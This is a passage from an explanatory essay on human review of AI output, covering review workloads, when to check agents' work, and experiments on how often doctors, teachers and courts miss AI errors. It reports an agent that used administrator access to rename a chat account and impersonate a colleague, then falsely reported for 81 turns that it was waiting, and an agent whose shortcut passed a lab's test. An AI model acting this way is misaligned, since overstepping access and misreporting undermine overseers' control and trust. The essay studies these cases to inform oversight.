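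Doubling capacity from *C* to 2*C* adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so the extra time is ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years, whatever the starting load. This is the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent cut of 95% in the load adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15%, by contrast, nearly doubles whatever time the office has left.

For this reason Naito would limit what enters review. The institution would cap its reviewers' hours, say at 100 a week, and set the cap below the workload at which its records show errors rising. Unfinished work would wait until the next week. Each submitter, once the institution had verified their identity, could send in a set number of items per period. Submissions would also have a size limit, based on things a clerk can count, such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application. Items over either limit could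 still get in if the submitter spent some of their own time. Naito gives the example of waiting several hours at an office that checks identity documents, though the paper doesn't recommend this in practice. Nobody would judge the content at this stage, because an AI judge might get it wrong and a human judge would use up the limited review hours.

The cap protects reviewers from overload, but the extra work remains. If demand keeps growing, the queue grows too, and the institution has to ration openly instead of rushing approvals. In Naito's simulations, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most runs lost this advantage if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. After ten years, half of the demand still exceeded capacity in the median run.

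All of this is theoretical. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and assumed the ranges of growth rates in the simulations instead of estimating them from data. The model is also meant only for fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people or organisations are held responsible for errors, and anyone may submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit. A hospital's fixed staff using AI for diagnosis does not, because the number of patients limits the work, and the same is probably true of the clinic in the sore-knee example. Still, the question of how to find enough time for review applies more widely. Laws such as the EU AI Act, in Article 14, set out what overseers must be able to do, but not how they will get the time to do it.

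### A company that doubled its output

At one software company, output has since grown faster than the capacity to review it. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

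| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 before the push. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

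Everyone's code got less scrutiny, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time, and they don't seem to have simply trusted AI code more. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they attracted about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in about 2,100 open-source AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very prolific people may account for it.

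Yet the code didn't visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change fell slightly over the period. If the missing review had been catching many serious faults, one might expect that share to rise.

Reversions are a poor measure of review, however. Developers revert a change only when a fault gets past the reviewer, somebody notices it, and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A flat reversion rate could mean that reviewers caught as much as ever, that they caught less while the AI wrote better code, or that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did. He and colleagues add that reversions miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for the safer changes. Their results on repairs are mixed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull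 requests, but without more records the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. Critics therefore can't point to damage, but supporters still have to explain why the share of changes with a written human comment could fall by nearly half with so little visible effect. One possible explanation is that much of the earlier review was already a formality. Another is that code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a loss of that knowledge wouldn't show up in the reversion rate.

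### Better AI or more reviewers

The critics' concern about nominal checks may hold even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, as the software company's results suggest it might. Naito argues that what counts in high-stakes fields is the total number of serious failures. If AI triples the applications to a regulator while better screening halves the regulator's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). Greater accuracy also doesn't reduce the work that follows a decision, and reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

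This answer depends on volume growing faster than the error rate falls. In a clinic with a stable number of patients, halving the errors in the drafts would halve the harm if doctors still caught the same share. The calculation also leaves out benefits, because three times as many applications may bring more good drugs as well as bad ones. Green would accept part of the reply, since his scheme lets a trustworthy algorithm make decisions largely alone when they need little discretion. In that case, though, the institution should defend the algorithm on its record and stop presenting a signature as the safeguard.

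The other reply is to hire more reviewers. Naito thinks this is worth doing but says it only postpones the problem unless the number of reviewers grows by as large a percentage each year as the work does. The software company's reviewer pool grew by half and still fell well behind. It is much less certain how long the work will keep growing at such rates. Naito starts from a finding that researchers who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. Those are one-time increases, but Naito estimates that they could produce growth of 10% to 27% a year while the tools spread, and calls this plausible but not established. Once nearly everyone has the tools, growth might slow enough for hiring to catch up.

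Oversight also depends on whether there are qualified reviewers to hire. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* draws on a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. They write that the author of a report used to do about 80% of the work and the expert reviewer about 20%, and that AI has more than reversed that split. A person with no background in the subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour or less, and an expert then spends hours correcting it or sometimes has to "let it go". These are impressions rather than measurements. But Tate and Yang also describe experts burning out and leaving while companies cut or stop hiring the junior staff who would have become the next expert reviewers.

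## The case for stepping in before the output is finished

An expert who spends hours correcting an AI-written report might have saved much of that time by talking to the person who requested it before the AI started writing. People who favour early intervention argue that a finished text hides the choices behind it, that early mistakes spread to everything built on them, that a polished draft biases readers towards what it already says, and that late corrections take more work and sometimes come too late.

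Some critics of output review, such as the lecturer Jeremy Grifski, don't propose checking AI work sooner. In *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, on The Renegade Coder, he raises the familiar complaints that reviewers skim, that there is too much output to review and that people's skills fade. But he sees no place for generative AI in his own field.

### What a finished text leaves out

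An early statement of the case is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. The essay contrasts judging a system by its results with judging it by whether each step is right. Engineers judged the James Webb Space Telescope the second way. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

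Their main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Doing the review means clarifying the question, searching for papers, dropping studies that are badly designed or tested very different people, and combining the rest. The answer might be a single sentence, and nothing in it would show that the search had missed half the trials, but someone who knows the field could see that from the search terms.

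Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to judge the steps. The results of long-range forecasts or policy decisions arrive too late to help, or never arrive. And a system built to score well on results may game the score. They are mainly concerned with how to build and train AI systems, but the first reason applies equally to a person reading a finished output, since a reviewer of a thirty-year forecast can check little except the reasoning.

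Stepping in partway works only if the task divides into steps that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, in machine learning, systems trained as a whole on final results have repeatedly outperformed systems built from understandable parts. Such training can also make the parts meaningless, so a person who stepped in halfway would find nothing they could understand. Current agents do write out plans and log their actions, but their explanations of those actions are often incomplete or wrong.

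Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology lab that was testing agents on fruit fly data. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the numbers passed the lab's test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

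The lab checked the work after the run was over, so the case shows that reviewers need to see the work, but not that they need to step in early. Reading the record afterwards is slow, though, while telling the agent beforehand to average each fly separately takes one sentence. In another example Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

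Hidden faults of this kind are common. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of the research runs that ended successfully. How much these errors matter depends on whether anyone will rely on the method again.

### How early mistakes spread

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Annotators looked back at each run and marked the error that decided the failure and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, and the first sign at about step 16.

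In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to add the files to the project.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because an AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators.

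Early errors also seem harder to trace afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents an automated tool that searches the record of a failed run for the decisive error. The tool found 19% to 26% of decisive errors in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. A bad plan is hard to spot in the record because the later steps are consistent with it. People might do better than the tool, but they would face the same difficulty.

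This evidence doesn't show that a person watching the run would have caught the error in time. When Zhao and colleagues had an AI monitor read runs as they unfolded, it detected at most 28.8% of the cases in which the agent could no longer recover, and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point. Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and fixed it. Someone who stepped in at every early mistake would therefore spend much of their time on problems the agent would have fixed itself. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often.

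### A ten-step example

Whether an early check beats a final one depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each has a 98% chance of going right regardless of how the earlier steps went. All ten go right in 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% of cases, so 18.3% of outputs are flawed. A final reviewer who catches and corrects 40% of the flawed outputs leaves 11.0% of all outputs flawed.

Now suppose the reviewer checks only the first two steps, and catches and corrects 60% of the cases in which either has gone wrong. At least one of those steps goes wrong in only 4.0% of tasks, and nobody checks the other eight, so 16.3% of outputs are still flawed. Final review leaves far fewer flawed outputs, even though the early reviewer catches a larger share of the errors in the steps they check.

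The result changes if the first two steps are harder and their errors are buried by the end. Let each of these steps go right only 90% of the time, so that at least one goes wrong in 19% of tasks. Let the final reviewer catch just 10% of the outputs with an early error, but still 40% of those whose only errors came later, which are another 12.1% of the total. Final review then leaves

0.19 × 0.9 + 0.121 × 0.6 = 24.4%.

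The early check cuts the share of tasks with an early error from 19% to 7.6%. The other eight steps all go right 85.1% of the time, so it leaves

1 − 0.924 × 0.851 = 21.4%.

| Outputs still flawed | All steps 98% reliable | First two steps 90% reliable, their errors buried |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Final review only | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Early check only | 16.3% | 21.4% |
| Both | 9.8% | 15.1% |

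The early check does better here only because early errors are both more common and harder to catch at the end. If they are common but the final reviewer still catches 40% of them, final review leaves 18.7% and does better. Final review also does better if early errors are hard to catch but rare, leaving 12.2% against 16.3% for the early check. In the right-hand column, the two would be equal if the final reviewer caught about 26% of the outputs with early errors instead of 10%. The best time to check therefore depends on where errors arise and how visible they remain.

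In the sore-knee example, a blood thinner missing from the medication list is an early error that doesn't show in the draft. A confusing sentence about when to come in is a late error that anyone reading the draft can see.

Real steps are not independent, although the example assumes they are. *seqBench* (2025), a test of multi-step reasoning, found that an error at an early step, such as the fifth, was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. An early check may therefore help more on longer tasks. But *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found that the first errors in failed runs clustered at the very beginning and the very end, and an early check can't catch the late ones.

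### Anchoring, rework and actions nobody can undo

A doctor who decides what a reply must cover before seeing the draft has something to compare it with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers form their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. It also suggests showing a range instead of a single figure. Researchers have tested the first remedy by varying whether the reviewer's judgment or the machine's recommendation comes first. The argument doesn't support every kind of early intervention, because a person who approves an AI-written plan has also seen the AI's answer first and may anchor on the plan instead of the draft.

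The argument that stepping in early saves time is familiar to programmers. In Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy recommends spending 30 minutes on a specification to save hours of review. Once the code exists, he says, corrections are slower and the team is more likely to have to throw the work away. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, sells software for this way of working. In the slides *Slop is a Skill Issue*, Dietert similarly argues that a 300-line plan is easier to read than thousands of lines of code, and that reading it catches misunderstandings early.

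Horthy's host, Joe Ruscio, describes some experienced founders who had a model generate the setup for their cloud servers in about a day. They expected to review it in a day or two but spent three weeks taking it apart, and ended up with a working system about a fifth of the original size. The story doesn't show how long they would have needed if they had designed it first.

Some mistakes can't be fixed by redoing the work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name. Requiring approval before any change to user accounts would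 have let a person refuse.

This concern applies mainly to agents that take actions as they work. Wang and colleagues' 95 runs consisted of questions and programming tasks in closed test environments, so they don't measure how often such agents do lasting damage.

### What earlier checks cost

Reviewers who lack time for one check are unlikely to have time for several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says a person cannot approve every action an agent takes on a long task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees, and proposes that people make decisions at a limited number of points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This saves time, but reviewers may become less careful with the remaining approvals as errors get rarer.

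An early check can reduce the total work if it prevents enough rework. Suppose reading a specification takes 30 minutes and catching a misunderstanding saves five hours. Catching a misunderstanding in one specification out of ten saves enough time to make up for reading all ten. A doctor who handles each message in two and a half minutes could not justify separately checking the plan for every reply, but improving the standing brief can be worthwhile because one change can benefit thousands of messages.

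Some programmers think people should not intervene in an agent's steps at all. Osmani argues in *Own the Outer Loop* that agents can already ship more than anyone can review, and that people should save their judgment for the decisions around the agent's work, with the help of logs and tests. Willison (2026) thinks the key skill is giving an agent clear instructions and then verifying the result, and that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Both views are compatible with writing a good brief but give little support to frequent checkpoints.

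Checkpoints also cause delays. The agent sits idle until someone answers, and that person has to drop other work and find out what the agent has been doing. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action, and would interrupt them only where a small mistake could become serious. Giving full instructions in advance has a drawback too. Scientists in the fruit fly lab worried that by writing a sufficiently detailed prompt, they would be doing the agent's thinking for it.

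A researcher can make some checks at a glance while an agent is still working. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a plot of their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look right even when the analysis contains an error. For example, one of the lab's programming languages counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

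A plan can also be as plausible and wrong as a finished text. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment with 248 people, found that many trusted flawed plans, and that letting people edit plans made the plans slightly worse on average. Supporters of reviewing plans can reply that a plan is shorter than the finished output, and that whoever set the task knows what it requires. A list of requirements did help Zhao and colleagues' AI monitor, which recognised 22% of failures caused by ignored requirements when it had the full list, against 3% when it had only the task's name. Yet the largest group of decisive errors in their study, 30.7%, came from acting on an unverified assumption. A plan built on such an assumption may be logical, so to catch the error a person has to test the assumption itself, for example by asking the patient what medication she takes.

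An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly. In 8.8% of the failures Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent chose a reasonable strategy and then failed to execute it. In one task in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the plan was correct but the agent often picked a trip that didn't match the request. More care over the plan would not have prevented that, so even people who favor planning still check the finished output. In the slides, Dietert repeatedly asks programmers to "please read the code", and Horthy has dropped his earlier advice to read only the plans.

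## How often reviewers catch errors in fluent text

To measure detection rates, researchers give reviewers AI output with known errors in it and count how many get through.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

One such experiment closely resembles the sore-knee example. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and send. The doctors worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

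Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, for a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors caught only a third of the faulty drafts, compared with 44% for the experts in *EduPanel*. Each doctor had four faulty drafts, so roughly 53 of the 80 replies would have reached patients with the error still in them. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four.

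For each faulty draft, between seven and nine doctors sent the AI's text unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A doctor can improve the tone of a reply without checking its facts, so a hospital's log of edits doesn't prove that its doctors review the drafts for errors.

Two of the errors were omissions. The reply about the stomach bug looks normal on its own. To see the problem, the doctor has to go back to the parent's message and consider what else could cause those symptoms, and only five of the 20 doctors addressed it. But the other two errors were visible in the draft itself, and most doctors missed those as well.

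After using the tool, 95% of the doctors called its drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. These answers are a poor guide to safety, because a doctor who misses an error has no reason to rate the tool lower. A hospital that surveyed its doctors instead of testing them with planted errors would have concluded that the system was working well.

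The study was small and had no group of doctors writing replies unaided, so it can't show how many would have missed the blood clot without a draft. Doctors might catch more errors in a real clinic, where mistakes can harm patients and where they may know the patient and can open the chart. But they might catch fewer if faulty drafts are less common there, since reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In the study, more than one draft in five was faulty, and Biro and colleagues still suspected that the many sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. A false alarm rate would be hard to define because doctors also edit sound drafts for tone or length.

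Doctors in live clinics also avoid some errors because they ignore most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three of the live pilots, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, though in one of them the figure later rose to 36%. The review also includes a simulated study in which about 7% of AI drafts to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. If 70 of 1,000 drafts are that dangerous, and doctors use one draft in five and miss two thirds of the errors in the drafts they use, about nine dangerous replies go out. This is only a rough guide, because the three figures come from different settings and doctors may be less likely to use a draft that is wrong. But the calculation shows that how often doctors use the drafts matters as much as how well they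 check them.

### Doctors with training in AI

Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of wrong advice from mistakes that doctors would make anyway. Qazi and colleagues included one in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

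Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 saw recommendations for the same cases without planted errors. Both groups had AI help, so the difference between them measures the effect of the errors.

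The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Doctors named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to.

| Average score | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
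|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted differences are larger than the gaps between the raw averages because they come from a statistical model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss averaged about 28 points per faulty case.

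NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial also gives no detection rate, because a doctor who reached the right diagnosis may have spotted the error or may never have opened the recommendation.

Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm, even though using the AI was optional. Like Skitka's flight experiment, this suggests that the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for gives limited protection. Training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained doctors, who might have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether a doctor is better off with advice that is wrong half the time than with none.

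### When the answer comes with a plausible explanation

Medical knowledge might protect people better than training in AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. It also varied how the AI justified its answers, which makes it the most direct test of whether plausible text misleads people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

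In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs of skin showed a dangerous cancer called melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, once with the AI's suggestion and once without. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The two mistakes were the system's own, so they may resemble real errors more closely than planted ones do.

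Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. On average, participants were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each type of presentation.

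| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong. The extra harm, compared with the bare answer, was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.035).

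A hospital or an app maker that looked only at the last column would choose the written explanation. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*).

When the AI gets ten of twelve answers right, the net gain is 7.7 points. The gain stays positive as long as the AI is right more than 61% of the time, assuming people would react the same way to a less accurate system. Compared with the bare answer, the explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong, so it helps on average whenever the AI is right more than 58% of the time. For a fairly accurate system, adding the explanation therefore gives the best average result but leaves people worst at catching the AI's errors.

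One model classified the image, and GPT-4V then wrote an explanation for that classification, whether or not it was correct. The explanations seldom contained invented details. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and a reader who looked back at the photograph could probably find some. Checking the explanation against the image would then have made the wrong answer seem more convincing.

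This is much closer to ordinary AI text than the coloured statements in Reber and Schwarz's fluency experiment. But a written explanation gives reasons as well as being easy to read, and this experiment doesn't show which of the two persuaded people.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in each photograph, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, the doctors' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall".

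The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The doctors were right only one time in nine, so even if they had adopted every wrong suggestion, their average accuracy could have fallen by only about 11 points, compared with the 21 points that laypeople lost. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would not have changed the average.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if those participants correctly diagnosed some of the images the AI got right and none of those it got wrong. The share of deferential people was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors. This supports the idea that experience helps, but the measure also counts ignorance as deference, because a student who can't recognise Lyme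 disease will get it wrong with or without a misleading suggestion. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had been less accurate on their own.

The results from Pakistan look quite different, perhaps because the tasks differed. Doctors there named the right disease in 90.5% of cases when the advice contained no planted errors, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a great deal, whereas accuracy in the skin experiment had very little room to fall. Most professional review is probably more like the Pakistani cases, since reviewers usually have some competence in what they review.

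The skin study has other limits. Doctors saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, nobody judged more than 12 images, and GPT-4V is now an old model. Xu and colleagues add that their prompt may have made the model's explanations sound more confident.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People also make mistakes when they review each other's work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece to test whether they correct an error less when they believe it came from an AI. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a tick or cross against each, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. All the teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

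The mark of 5 was wrong in both versions. In one, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "Algorithm" | Adjusted difference |
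|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 |
| Mark too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had. The difference was 0.300 points after adjusting for teacher characteristics such as age and education. The study's headline figure of 22% is this difference divided by the 1.384-point distance from the fair mark under the colleague's label. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. That estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a similar effect, but an analysis of harsh and generous marks together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

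The main problem was that teachers anchored on the harsh mark whether they thought a colleague or an AI had set it, as Silicon Canals points out in a close reading of the paper. On average, teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark removed about 54% of the three-point error, and those who thought an AI had set it removed about 47%. Both groups had the ticks and crosses on screen.

Other accounts simplify the result. *AI blind spot*, published by Monash University, one researcher's own institution, has a subtitle about whether people trust algorithms more than their own judgement. The experiment instead compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a colleague. The article also says that the AI label made teachers much less likely to correct a harsh mark, but the main result is an average distance, which could rise because more teachers left the mark at 5 or because they raised it by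 less. Calculating a detection rate would therefore require deciding whether a teacher who raises the mark from 5 to 6 has caught the error.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, attributes the asymmetry to people reading strictness as competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The paper reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions, but its analysis of causes describes the AI label as raising perceived ability when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their own marks, and Silicon Canals notes that someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it.

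The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash University presents this as one of the most striking findings, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. The effect appeared even though the teachers were generally sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

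The experiment used only a number, not fluent text, and the correct answer was easy to work out. It therefore measures reluctance to overrule a source, whereas the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study first had to notice that something was wrong. Each teacher marked one exercise in a short survey, and no real student's grade depended on it. Teachers marking a pile of essays without ticks or crosses might rely more on the AI's mark or more on their own judgement.

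### Invented citations in courts and at conferences

Outside experiments, the best-documented errors are references to things that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a public database of court decisions about such material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

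The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

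Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who have no professional to check their work, but experienced lawyers make the same mistake. In a High Court case in London, a senior Crown prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a post on The Cedar Lounge Revolution, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

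Judges can miss invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases, which AI may have invented. A lawyer for one side had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

*Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Several reviewers normally read each paper there, but their main job is to judge the research, and they may never have tried to look up the references.

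None of these counts gives a detection rate, because they include only the misses. When a lawyer finds an invented case in an AI draft and deletes it, nobody records the catch. If the 2,184 cases in the database were the only misses, the database would look the same whether people had caught another 2,184 inventions before filing (a 50% detection rate) or another 216,216 (99%).

The number of misses is also uncertain. A case enters the database only after an opponent, a clerk or a judge notices the problem and a court writes about it. In a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. The conference figure avoids part of this problem because somebody checked the accepted papers for invented references, but it covers only those papers. To judge how well the reviewers did, we would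 also need to know how many papers with invented references they rejected or had the authors correct, and whether the references contributed to those decisions.

For the same reason, the threefold growth of the database in less than ten months doesn't show that lawyers are checking less carefully. More people are using AI for legal work. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Even if lawyers caught a constant share of inventions, the number they missed would rise with use. Judges have also learned to look for invented cases, and the database may now include older decisions that were missing before.

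The cases show that errors get past reviewers even when checking is easy. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists, so many of these failures probably involved people who never looked. That makes the cases weak evidence of how well people detect errors when they try. These errors are also the easiest kind to prove afterwards. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. Such an argument may cite only real cases, and if the lawyer misses the flaw, the opponent has no reason to point it out.

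## Whether tools and AI assistance make reviewers better

The primary care doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts had no help finding the errors. A hospital could give them a tool that marks doubtful sentences, a signal of how reliable each draft is, time to look things up, or a second AI system that checks the first. If such help raised the detection rate far enough without causing too many false alarms, much of the criticism of output review might no longer apply. Several of these aids have improved people's results in experiments, though not always by helping them catch more errors.

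### Marking doubtful passages

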